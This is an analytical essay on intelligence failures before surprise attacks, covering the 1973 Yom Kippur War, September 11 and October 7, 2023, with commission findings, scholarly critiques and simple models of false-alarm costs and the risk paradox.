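Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, goes further. He argues that Zeira deliberately misled his superiors about the devices, that Dayan probably knew the truth, and that the conception does not explain what Zeira did. Raz also argues that Dayan wanted the Arabs to attack first so that the war would end with a new defensive line. The evidence that others believed the devices were working is fairly strong, but the motive Raz attributes to Dayan is harder to accept. Riedel reports that by late on October 7 Dayan was close to a mental breakdown and talking of the destruction of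 Israel. That would be odd if he had wanted the attack, although he may have overestimated how well the regular army would hold.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission's interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Zeira and his research department held to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had no grounds for his absolute promise to give the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. In the last days before the war, his department explained away many warnings by treating the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise.

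The promise did as much harm as the mistaken forecast. The Agranat Commission found that commanders had relied on it and so had prepared no detailed plan for regular forces to stop a full attack on both fronts by themselves. The commission also held that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of the week and an extensive one by October 5 at the latest, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. The readiness of Egyptian and Syrian forces to attack was enough reason to mobilize.

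The commission called for the removal of Zeira, Shalev and Elazar. It cleared Dayan of personal responsibility because he had followed his military advisers, and it praised Meir for mobilizing on the morning of the attack. Yitzhak Rabin, then a minister in Meir's government and later prime minister, said he could not accept a report that blamed the army and spared the politicians, according to Al-Monitor (2013). He had a point, because the ministers had helped to shape the bad advice that the commission faulted the army for giving them. Dayan told the American ambassador after the war that he had felt "utter contempt" for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies, and his intelligence officers knew they were reporting to people who agreed with them.

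### How an exercise became a cover

Egypt disguised its preparations for war as a military exercise. Its newspapers announced that the exercise on the canal would run from October 1 to October 7. The army called up reservists, canceled leave and moved ammunition to the front. Israeli analysts had watched similar exercises, and none had led to war. People respond less and less to an alarming event that keeps recurring without harm, which psychologists call habituation.

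The spring scare had also changed what looked normal along the canal. When the Egyptian army stood down in May, it left many artillery units, much of its bridging equipment for the canal, and its anti-aircraft missiles near the front. Egypt therefore had less to move in October, and analysts who compared the canal with its recent state saw a smaller change.

The Egyptians told almost none of their soldiers in advance that they were going to war. After the war, Israeli interrogators surveyed 4,000 prisoners and found only one who had known on October 3 that war would begin on the 6th. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known by October 4. About 95 percent of the prisoners learned of the war on the morning of the attack. An Israeli spy in an ordinary Egyptian unit would therefore have sincerely reported that the unit was taking part in an exercise.

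### The arithmetic of false alarms

Mobilizing an army of reservists takes people away from their work and frightens the public, so no country can do it at every rumor. Suppose an alert does 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 units if an attack is coming. If the probability of attack is *p*, the alert prevents 50*p* units of harm on average, which is more than it causes whenever *p* is above 2%.

At that threshold, 49 of every 50 alerts are false. Fifty alerts cost 50 units, and the one that precedes an attack saves 50, so the defender breaks even. At a probability of 10%, ten alerts cost 10 units and save 50, although nine of the ten are false. Most alerts raised under the best possible policy will therefore look like mistakes.

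This also means that a "low probability" of war is not a sufficient reason to forgo an alert. In this example, an alert isn't worth its cost at 1% but is well worth it at 5%, and an official might describe either figure as low. Elazar seems to have understood this. On October 5, he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. But he and Dayan put off calling up the reserves, which was more expensive and mattered more. Shmuel Even, who treats the alert as an example of risk management in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019), writes that the two men misjudged how badly the regular forces would struggle before the reserves arrived.

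The officer who gives the warning has costs of his own. Suppose that he loses standing after every false alarm, and that this matters to him as much as 9 units. For him, an alert costs 1 unit if the attack comes and 10 if it does not. His break-even probability is given by:

50*p* = *p* + 10(1 − *p*)

The solution is 10/59, or about 17%. Between 2% and 17%, the country would gain from an alert, but the officer will keep quiet. At 10%, for instance, his silence saves 1 unit but leaves the country with an expected loss of 5. This assumes he feels the whole loss from a missed attack. If he expects others to share the blame, his threshold will be higher.

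Israeli military intelligence tended to penalize people for raising the alarm. *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* (Keinon) reports that it reprimanded an officer who warned shortly before the war that Syria would attack. According to an obituary in The Jewish Chronicle, Zeira told a colleague that his service's job was "to safeguard the nation's nerves" and not to undermine the economy. Everyone had also seen his standing rise after he opposed the alert in May.

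An adversary can exploit a high threshold with only a few exercises. Suppose its exercises look exactly like preparations for war. If there are *n* exercises for each real attack, the chance that any one build-up is real is 1 in *n* + 1. (In Bayes' rule, each exercise makes a build-up more likely when no attack is coming, so a build-up becomes weaker evidence of an attack.) The adversary needs 49 exercises per attack to keep a defender who alerts at anything above 2% from alerting, but only five for the officer with the 17% threshold.

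Defenders can make this harder by looking for events that accompany an attack but not an exercise, such as the departure of the Soviet families, and by making alerts cheaper. If an alert cost a fifth of a unit, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%, and the adversary would have to hold about 250 exercises to bring the probability below that. The training and supplies from Blue-White were useful whether or not a war followed, so the alert cost Israel less than it appeared to when no war came in May.

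### Closed minds or a closed system

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, look for the cause in the personalities of leading intelligence officers. The *need for cognitive closure* is a desire for a definite answer, even a poor one, rather than continued uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early answer and then freeze, meaning they stop taking in evidence against it. On this account, Zeira and some of his senior analysts froze on the view that an attack was unlikely.

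Zeira's behavior fits a high need for closure. The Agranat Commission noted his great self-confidence and his readiness to act as final arbiter in intelligence matters. He declined to call up extra analysts on October 1. Colleagues with access to much of the same information reached other conclusions, and at least four high-ranking intelligence officers urged more preparation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. But nobody gave Zeira a psychological test in 1973, so scholars infer his need for closure largely from the conduct it is supposed to explain. If he had been right again in October, people might have seen the same conduct as steadiness.

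The main objection is that this account blames individuals for a structural fault. The conception was already established when Zeira took over in October 1972. Shalev told the commission that he had been willing to reassess it from time to time, but his estimates never departed from it. Only military intelligence produced national assessments, and the Mossad had no authority to contest them. Riedel describes a closed loop in which analysts and political leaders confirmed each other's low opinion of the Arabs. American intelligence made the same mistake without Zeira in charge, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the Americans assumed that the Israelis knew best. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) argues that much of the pattern returned under different officers before October 7, 2023.

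The structural account better explains why nobody corrected the error. Dissenters had no regular way to get their views to Meir, and some lacked information that would have strengthened their case. The intelligence officer of Israel's Northern Command, who thought that Syria was preparing for war, did not know that Hussein had warned of the same thing. Personality still mattered, because the system gave so much power to one office and had no safeguard if its holder disliked doubt, as Zeira did. His predecessor, Aharon Yariv, had been more willing to hear conflicting assessments, and Israel might have fared better if he had still been in the post.

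## Failure of imagination: September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist network based in Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The attackers were a small group, whereas Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War began with attacks by fleets and armies that the defenders already knew well.

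A bipartisan commission published its report on the attacks in July 2004. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, told reporters that day that the government's failure was "above all, a failure of imagination." The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoting the remark in Slate's *Show Me the Money*, found this strange because the report described many officials who had predicted something very like the attack.

### What the Commission meant

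"Foresight-and Hindsight," the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report that assesses what went wrong, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It says the use of an airliner as a weapon was "imaginable, and imagined," but the government never took the possibility seriously enough to analyze it and prepare. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, argues in the essay collection *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) that the public and many scholars have since misread the phrase "failure of imagination." The Commission was describing a fault in the whole system, which is why it wanted to make imagination a bureaucratic routine rather than simply call for more imaginative analysts.

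The failure also concerned scale. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. In 1995, the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. It listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. By 1997 the agencies had learned that Osama bin Laden led his own organization, but their update that year mentioned him in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. They completed no other estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

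Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, complained on September 4, 2001 that officials had never settled how dangerous al-Qaeda was. Some implicitly treated it as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Clarke asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds, and the Commission points out that even he did not write "thousands."

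### Not conceiving, not believing, not acting

"Failure of imagination" can mean that people did not conceive of an attack, did not believe it would happen, or did not act on the threat. All three happened before September 11, and each needs a different remedy.

Most of the officials responsible had conceived of an attack by aircraft. In 1995, a captured bomb plotter told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998, the intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. But the attacks people pictured were usually a little different from what happened. NORAD, the military command responsible for North American air defense, held exercises against aircraft used as weapons, but the planes in them always came from overseas, which gave fighter pilots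 time to intercept them. A commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore consulted widely in 1996, but it worried mainly about bombs in luggage and cargo and did not mention suicide hijackings.

Disbelief was more common. In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, wrote a paper on the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden's followers. They listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios but judged it unlikely, calling it "an option of last resort." They reasoned that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and that a suicide mission offered no opportunity for dialogue. This reasoning resembles the Israeli conception of 1973. The analysts drew on genuine intelligence, including a December 1998 report to President Bill Clinton that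 bin Laden was involved in a plan to take hostages to win Abdel Rahman's release, and they fairly described what earlier hijackers had wanted. But suicide bombers had driven trucks into two American embassies in East Africa a year before the FAA paper.

Someone planning a NORAD exercise proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped it early on because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and because they thought it too unrealistic.

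Clarke's 1998 exercise shows that people had conceived of the attack and taken it seriously, but still did nothing effective about it. In his scenario, a terrorist group stole a small business jet from an Atlanta airfield, packed it with explosives and headed for a target in Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from an air base in Virginia, but they would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

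An imaginative analyst can supply a scenario that nobody has thought of. Persuading skeptics takes evidence or a better account of what the enemy wants. The officials at Clarke's exercise instead needed a procedure for getting an order from the president within minutes, and somebody with the authority to make them set one up.

### Policy, capabilities and management

The other three failures the Commission identified mostly concern why so little was done. On policy, it found that officials in the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable and never formally discussed it. Every year from 1998 to 2001, officials warned the Taliban, the movement sheltering bin Laden there, that the United States would hold it responsible for his attacks. Al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, and neither president retaliated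 before September 11. The Commission linked this caution to the failure of imagination, since a larger effort must have looked disproportionate to leaders who didn't expect thousands of deaths.

The government relied on institutions left over from the Cold War for its capabilities. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 options for striking al-Qaeda and recommended none of them. The FBI could not combine what its field agents knew and relate it to national priorities.

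The 9/11 Commission compared the government's management to a hospital where each specialist orders tests and prescribes drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. In December 1998, George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally directed the other intelligence agencies, wrote in a memorandum that "We are at war" and that he wanted no resources or people spared. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, since the CIA was already doing all it could.

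### Four steps against surprise attack

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence officers spent decades working out how to forestall a surprise attack, chiefly by the Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission found four steps common to nearly all their methods. First, analysts think about how an enemy might launch an attack. Second, they choose indicators, which are observable events that would suggest an enemy is preparing one of the most dangerous kinds of attack. Third, the agencies collect intelligence on those indicators where they can. Fourth, the government adopts defenses that would deflect such an attack or at least give earlier warning of it.

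The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks, but it never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. It also had no red team (a group that plans as the adversary would) working on the question. The Commission believed that a red team would soon have noticed the plotters' hardest problem, which was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet, something terrorists had never done before.

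Anyone who had seen that problem could have derived indicators from it, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The Center drew up no such list. A good list would have required care, because some signs were much weaker evidence than others. The FAA remarked in early September 2001 that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools. This was true, so attendance alone was very weak evidence. A suspected extremist who could barely fly and wanted time on a Boeing 747 simulator was much rarer when no attack was being planned, so he should have raised the estimated probability of an attack far more.

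Because nobody had chosen indicators, nobody asked the agencies to collect information on flight training. Two reports about it still arrived that summer. Tenet heard about one on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the government's warnings.

The FAA responded to specific, credible threats but did not systematically study how each layer of airline security would hold up against hijackers who meant to die. The Commission listed changes that such a study could have suggested: longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights, stronger cockpit doors, and different training for crews and air traffic controllers. According to Kaplan, the intelligence agencies had given the FAA the names of 12 suspected terrorists by September 11, while their own watchlist contained thousands.

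Analysts applied the four steps to al-Qaeda's pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone had otherwise used them regularly. It concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." This conclusion leaves open how well the methods would have worked against a small group of men who lived quietly and bought airline tickets.

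### What the agencies knew separately

In the spring and summer of 2001, intelligence agencies received more reports of coming attacks than at any time since the end of 1999. President Bush's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how officials responded abroad by closing the embassy in Yemen, moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and working with 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells.

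U.S. agencies did far less at home than overseas, partly because most threat reports that mentioned a location mentioned one abroad. On July 5, officials from the immigration service, the FAA and other domestic agencies attended a briefing on the threat and left believing they could not send advisories to their field offices. The president's briefing of August 6 included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th briefing article that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country. The agencies that tracked foreign terrorists were looking for attacks abroad, and domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the United States, so no one was looking for foreigners coming to attack American cities.

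American intelligence had noticed two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, 20 months before the attacks. In late 1999, the NSA intercepted communications about men called Khalid and Nawaf, whom officials suspected of belonging to "an operational cadre." The NSA could have found Nawaf's full name in its own database, but it believed other agencies had to request such research. CIA officers tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa. They lost him in Bangkok. On January 15, he and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. In March, several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened a cable reporting Hazmi's flight, but none acted on it. The CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist.

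On June 11, 2001, FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing met an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst in New York. The FBI analyst showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why anyone had taken them. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but did not mention them. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from another case. She did not tell them because of the restrictions on giving intelligence to criminal investigators, known as "the wall." Mihdhar, who had left the United States the year before, received a new visa on June 13 and flew to New York on July 4.

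In late August, another FBI analyst found the old cables and immediately saw what they meant. Both men went onto the watchlist on August 24. The request to search for Mihdhar went to the FBI's New York office marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. An experienced *Cole* investigator wanted to join the search, but the analyst in charge told him that the wall prevented it. According to the Commission, she had misunderstood the rules. The search was assigned to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

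Hazmi and Mihdhar had used their real names in the United States, and the Commission thought a much larger effort might, with luck, have found them. It doubted that the watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks. Neither man was one of the pilots, and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Detaining Hazmi and Mihdhar might still have derailed the plot.

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools, because an "inordinate number" of people under investigation were attending such schools in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks. He had in mind bombs on planes, not suicide pilots,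 and the Commission did not believe that his memo would have exposed the plot, though it might have made headquarters more receptive the following month.

On August 15, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with $32,000 in the bank and little knowledge of flying, who wanted to learn to take off and land a 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents suspected he was planning to hijack a plane. To get a foreign intelligence warrant to search his laptop, they had to connect him to a foreign power or terrorist group, and headquarters did not think they had done so. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people worked up, the supervisor there said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent answered that no such attack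 would take place.

On September 13, the British government received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, which would have settled the argument over the warrant. Tenet had known about Moussaoui's arrest for weeks, but the acting director of the FBI did not learn of it, or of his own agents' search for Mihdhar, until September 11.

Another clue concerned the plot's main planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. CIA analysts had been following reports since April about a terrorist they knew only as "Mukhtar." According to a June report, Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States. A cable on August 28 gave his nickname as Mukhtar, but nobody made the connection. The CIA had assigned his case to a branch that hunted fugitives, so no unit was responsible for analyzing new information about him.

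It is hard to say how much all this would have revealed if one person had seen it. Gary Schmitt, a specialist in intelligence, argues in *Truth to Power?* that there were "way too few 'dots' to connect", because the CIA had no source in al-Qaeda's leadership and had overheard only fragments of conversation. The Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a critique by a former CIA officer, treats the lack of spies in al-Qaeda as the fundamental failure, which is close to David Kahn's explanation of Pearl Harbor. Schmitt is probably right that analysts could not have outlined the plot from these fragments. But in 2001 the Americans had the names of two attackers living in their own country, which was more concrete than anything they had in 1941, and the FBI could have detained those men without understanding what they planned.

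Clarke doubted that a warning about a possible suicide hijacking would have made a difference. He testified that it would have been "just one more speculative theory among many", because there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. A filter that rejected 99% of the false reports would still have let through 1,000 of every 100,000. Indicators chosen in advance would have helped officials search the reports, but only for the kinds of attack that someone had already decided to study.

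### Disputes over the diagnosis

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) still uses the language of imagination, warning in a report looking back at the attacks that America's adversaries are "working in imaginative ways." Many specialists doubt that a government can do much with the advice to be more imaginative. Kaplan asked how anyone could order this of bureaucrats, and noted that colleagues tend to dismiss imaginative people. People thought Clarke was obsessed with bin Laden, and colleagues at the State Department called his counterpart there a "one-note-Johnny nut case." Schmitt thinks a new National Intelligence Estimate would have buried any fresh idea under existing views, since analytic institutions don't normally overturn their own assumptions unless someone asks them to argue the other side.

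Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, was even more pessimistic. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Posner believed that there are strong limits on what anyone can do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that the United States had probably already reached them.

The Commission's four steps partly answer these doubts, because people of ordinary imagination can follow them like a checklist. But the FAA's analysts had effectively begun the first step in 1999, when they wrote down the right scenario and then ranked it last. A routine can ensure that somebody considers an attack, but not that they judge it correctly.

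The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Observations on the "9/11 Commission Report"* (2004) objects that the Commission drew its lessons from "one case alone" and so risked preparing the country for a repeat of the same attack. The airlines' hijacking procedures had the same fault, since they were based on what earlier hijackers had done.

Other critics argued that the Commission's remedies did not fit its diagnosis. The Commission's best-known proposals were a national intelligence director with power over budgets and a national counterterrorism center, and Congress adopted many of its recommendations in 2004. Long and Rovner (2005) titled their article on the Commission and intelligence reform *The Perils of Shallow Theory*. Falkenrath (2004), a former White House official, argues in his review essay *The 9/11 Commission Report* that the Commission did not base its recommendations on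 its own analysis of the events before the attacks. He also argues that it did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or identify the officials responsible. Posner argued that the Commission exaggerated the benefits of central control.

The criticism is strongest for the failure of imagination, since a new director would not obviously make anyone take a strange scenario more seriously. A joint center does address the failure to share information about Mihdhar and Hazmi, but the Commission recorded a case in which the agencies shared intelligence widely under their old organization. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda plotters and a customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border to bomb Los Angeles airport, intelligence reached even local police departments and airport managers. At the time, the danger was on the evening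 news and the agencies were already worried about computer failures at the new year.

Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, argues in *The Pretend Fix* (The National Interest) that the intelligence agencies had given strong strategic warning and that the Commission left much of that warning out of its report. He was defending his own profession, but the FAA's record supports him. As Marrin recounts, the FAA knew in 1994 that passengers could legally carry short-bladed knives and that hijackers could use them. Between April 1 and September 11, 2001, it produced as many as 105 daily intelligence summaries for airline executives, almost half of which mentioned bin Laden or al-Qaeda, but it ordered no new security measures. Airlines had pressed for years to keep security costs down, and no terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. Marrin concludes that better analysis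 of suicide hijackings would have gone through the same process without effect unless it had uncovered the plot itself.

He also observes that every suicide hijacking begins as an ordinary one. A stronger cockpit door would have hindered the attackers even if the FAA had expected them to demand the release of prisoners. But cooperating with hijackers is sensible if they want to land and negotiate, so only someone who took the possibility of a suicide attack seriously would have taught crews to resist.

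## Attacks dismissed as implausible: October 7, 2023

The FAA's analysts came up with the idea of a suicide hijacking in 1999 but called it a last resort. The Israeli officers who guarded the border with the Gaza Strip needed less imagination, because by 2022 they had the attack plan of Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza. Hamas carried out much of that plan on October 7, 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday. Its fighters and other armed Gazans killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages.

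The political scientist James Wirtz tries to explain in *Theory of Surprise* why defenders disbelieve such plans. He based his theory on the writings of Michael Handel, a strategist at the U.S. Naval War College who died in 2001, and later applied it to October 7 in Military Strategy Magazine. It has five propositions. Surprise briefly leaves the opponent unable to resist, so an attacker can do things that would be impossible in an ordinary war. This attracts the weaker side, which expects to lose an ordinary war. The resulting plans look so reckless that the stronger side dismisses the signs of them, which protects the attacker. The stronger side makes this mistake because it judges each plan as if its own forces would be ready to resist. Once the surprise fades, ordinary war returns and the stronger side usually wins.

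Most of the evidence about October 7 comes from Israeli services that investigated themselves. The army began publishing its findings in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, followed in March. The army's inquiries did not examine political leaders' decisions. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and politicians were arguing over who should appoint its members, as Yonatan reported in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (2026).

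### The first three hours

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described war as a duel in which each side does all it can to frustrate the other. Wirtz argues that complete surprise suspends the duel. A commander with no opponent can predict when a unit will reach a town from the distance and its trucks' speed, since nobody is blocking the road or blowing up the bridges. The effect ends when the victims understand what is happening. On September 11, each plane had too few hijackers to keep control against determined passengers, and the passengers on the fourth plane fought back once they learned by telephone what was going on.

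The opening assault on October 7 involved 1,175 attackers, and only 671 Israeli soldiers were available to respond, according to Ynetnews' *What we've learned*, a summary of the army's findings. About 5,500 attackers eventually crossed. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that they came through 114 breaches in the border fence, by sea and by paraglider, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. The attack began at 6:29 a.m. The first Israeli drone strike came at 7:15 and the first fighter jet strike at 7:55. Hamas met little resistance for about three hours, when most of the killing and hostage-taking happened, according to Goldenberg's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (2025).

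The border was almost undefended, though in some places local guards slowed the attackers or drove them off. Hamas also worked to prolong the surprise. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a scholarly article on the attack, describes how cheap drones disabled about 100 remotely operated machine guns and the cellular towers that carried pictures from the border cameras. Fighters overran the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, and those of both its brigades. Army sources told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas had completely defeated the division before 7 a.m. Israeli commanders were awake by then, but staff in the army's command bunker knew about only 55 percent of what was happening on the ground, too little for the commanders to fight effectively.

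### Why the weaker side gambles

A strong army can usually win by wearing its enemy down, so it has little reason to stake everything on surprise. It may even prefer to announce its plans, as the United States did in 2001 when it told the Taliban that it would attack unless they handed over the al-Qaeda leaders. According to Wirtz, Hamas wanted to seize and hold the land between Gaza and the West Bank, which it could never have done against an alert Israeli army.

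Wirtz thinks that weak attackers become so fascinated by what surprise makes possible that they neglect what will happen next. He suggests that Hamas expected Israel to answer with air strikes, not an invasion. But *'Jericho Wall'*, a Ynetnews report on the evidence given to a military review panel, describes at least one Hamas commander who opposed the attack because of how Israel would respond. Raad Saad, the head of operations, had turned the idea into a detailed plan, but he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. His superiors, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post.

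### The risk paradox

In a 1977 article on the Yom Kippur War, Handel argued that the riskier a surprise attack is, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes." Scholars call this the risk paradox. A bold plan would probably fail if the victim prepared for it, but the victim does not prepare because the plan seems too bold to believe.

A simple calculation shows when a bolder plan really is safer. Let *d* be the chance that a plan works against a defender who is ready, *s* the chance that it works against one who is not, and *a* the chance that the defender is ready. The plan's overall chance of success is:

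*ad* + (1 − *a*)*s*

Suppose a modest raid would succeed 30% of the time against a ready defender and 90% against an unready one. The defender finds the raid believable and has an 80% chance of being ready, so the raid has a 42% chance of success. A much bolder plan would succeed only 2% of the time against a ready defender and 80% against an unready one. If the defender thinks it absurd and has only a 20% chance of being ready, the bold plan has a 64% chance of success.

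The paradox holds only if the defender's disbelief grows quickly enough as the plan gets bolder. In this example, the bold plan is the better choice only if the defender's chance of being ready is below about 49%. Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor benefited from American disbelief but also ended it, which is one reason the Japanese carriers could not surprise the Americans again at Midway.

Israeli intelligence first learned in 2018 of the Hamas plan it called Jericho Wall, and obtained a far more detailed version in May 2022. The plan described a rocket barrage, drone attacks on the cameras and guns along the fence, and fighters on paragliders and motorcycles who would capture army posts and villages. It gave no date, but officers understood that Hamas meant to attack on a Sabbath or a holiday. The heads of military intelligence, Southern Command and the Gaza Division heard about the plan, and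 intelligence leaders judged it unrealistic. General Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, did not learn of the plan until after the war had begun.

Civilians also found the idea hard to believe. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller about undercover agents, rejected as "implausible" a script in which Hamas stormed the fence, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025).

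The army's response to smaller threats is better evidence for the paradox. In September 2023, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited raid so likely that they wanted to strike Hamas first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent more infantry to the border and alerted the air force. No raid came, and many officers concluded that Hamas was afraid to attack.

Officials responded similarly on the night before the attack. Hamas members in Gaza activated 45 Israeli SIM cards, and at 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned other agencies that this and other signs might point to an offensive (Michigan Public, 2025). Officials played down the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. In phone calls at about midnight and 3 a.m., senior officers agreed that Hamas was training or, at worst, preparing an isolated attempt to take hostages. They sent small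 special teams south, which was a sensible precaution against a kidnapping. Within about two weeks, the army had twice taken precautions against a small attack but took no comparable precautions against the large one, although many of the early signs would have been the same for both.

The officers were also missing a source of information that night, because a technical system belonging to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was down from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. The unit's commander said he had reported the fault, but the report did not reach the army's leaders. As with the listening devices of 1973, they may have been reassured by hearing nothing from a system that was off.

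### Judging the plan against an army that was awake

In Wirtz's account, the stronger side correctly judges that an enemy plan would fail in a fight. In terms of the calculation above, it estimates *d* and treats the result as the plan's overall chance of success. The Israeli officers who thought Jericho Wall would fail against a ready army were probably right, but they took this as a reason not to get ready.

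When someone at a meeting asked General Eliezer Toledano, who headed Southern Command, about a mass attack through the fence, he said that thousands of people could not rush into Israel "on the ground without us thwarting it." The fence had cost more than a billion dollars, but the army apparently never tested it, even though a few dozen Hamas fighters had broken through an earlier version in a 2016 simulation.

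The army had a plan for an invasion and activated it nine minutes after the attack began. But the worst case it had prepared for was 70 attackers crossing at four to eight places, and the opening assault alone was nearly 17 times as large. "The army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible," said Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser whom Wirtz quotes.

Junior soldiers came much closer to the truth. The border observers, young women who watched the camera feeds, reported that Hamas was flying drones near the fence every day and had built a copy of an Israeli observation post to practice on. In July 2023, an intelligence analyst reported that Hamas's exercises matched at least part of the Jericho Wall plan. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, a noncommissioned officer argued that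 the plan was operational, and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario." She contacted the division again in late September, and he put off the discussion until after the holiday.

These soldiers' superiors mostly accepted their observations but rejected their conclusions. More observations of Hamas training would have done little to change that, because the disagreement was about what Hamas could achieve. *Bringing Politics Back In* quotes a warning message from the weeks before the attack. Its writer thought there would probably be too little warning to prevent the attack, and urged the army to start planning how to limit the damage, which it could do without predicting a date.

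Wirtz gives the officers too much credit when he says they judged the military balance accurately. They knew that Hamas could not beat the Israeli army, but they underestimated Hamas's abilities. They expected Hamas to cross at eight points at most, but it had more than 60 attack routes. A later review led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, found that Hamas had spent the year before the attack improving its rocket force, its explosive drones and its means of breaching the fence, and that the army had not fully dealt with these signs. By then only three junior people remained in the department that was supposed to warn of an invasion.

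Roni Numa, the retired general who leads the review of Jericho Wall, said in July 2026, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas" (Israel National News, *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, 2026). This was partly an ordinary failure to learn about an enemy, and it could have happened even if officers had asked what Hamas might do before meeting any resistance.

### When ordinary war returned

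The officers' view of the balance of forces proved correct within a day or two. Hamas had hoped to reach the cities of Be'er Sheva, Ashdod and Ashkelon, but its advance toward the West Bank ended near the town of Ofakim, about halfway there. Its plan called for killing at least 600 civilians in Ofakim, but the attackers killed 33. The army regained control within hours, although it took days to clear the area. Israel then invaded Gaza. By the end of February 2025, Sinwar was dead, and the war had killed more than 48,000 Palestinians, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

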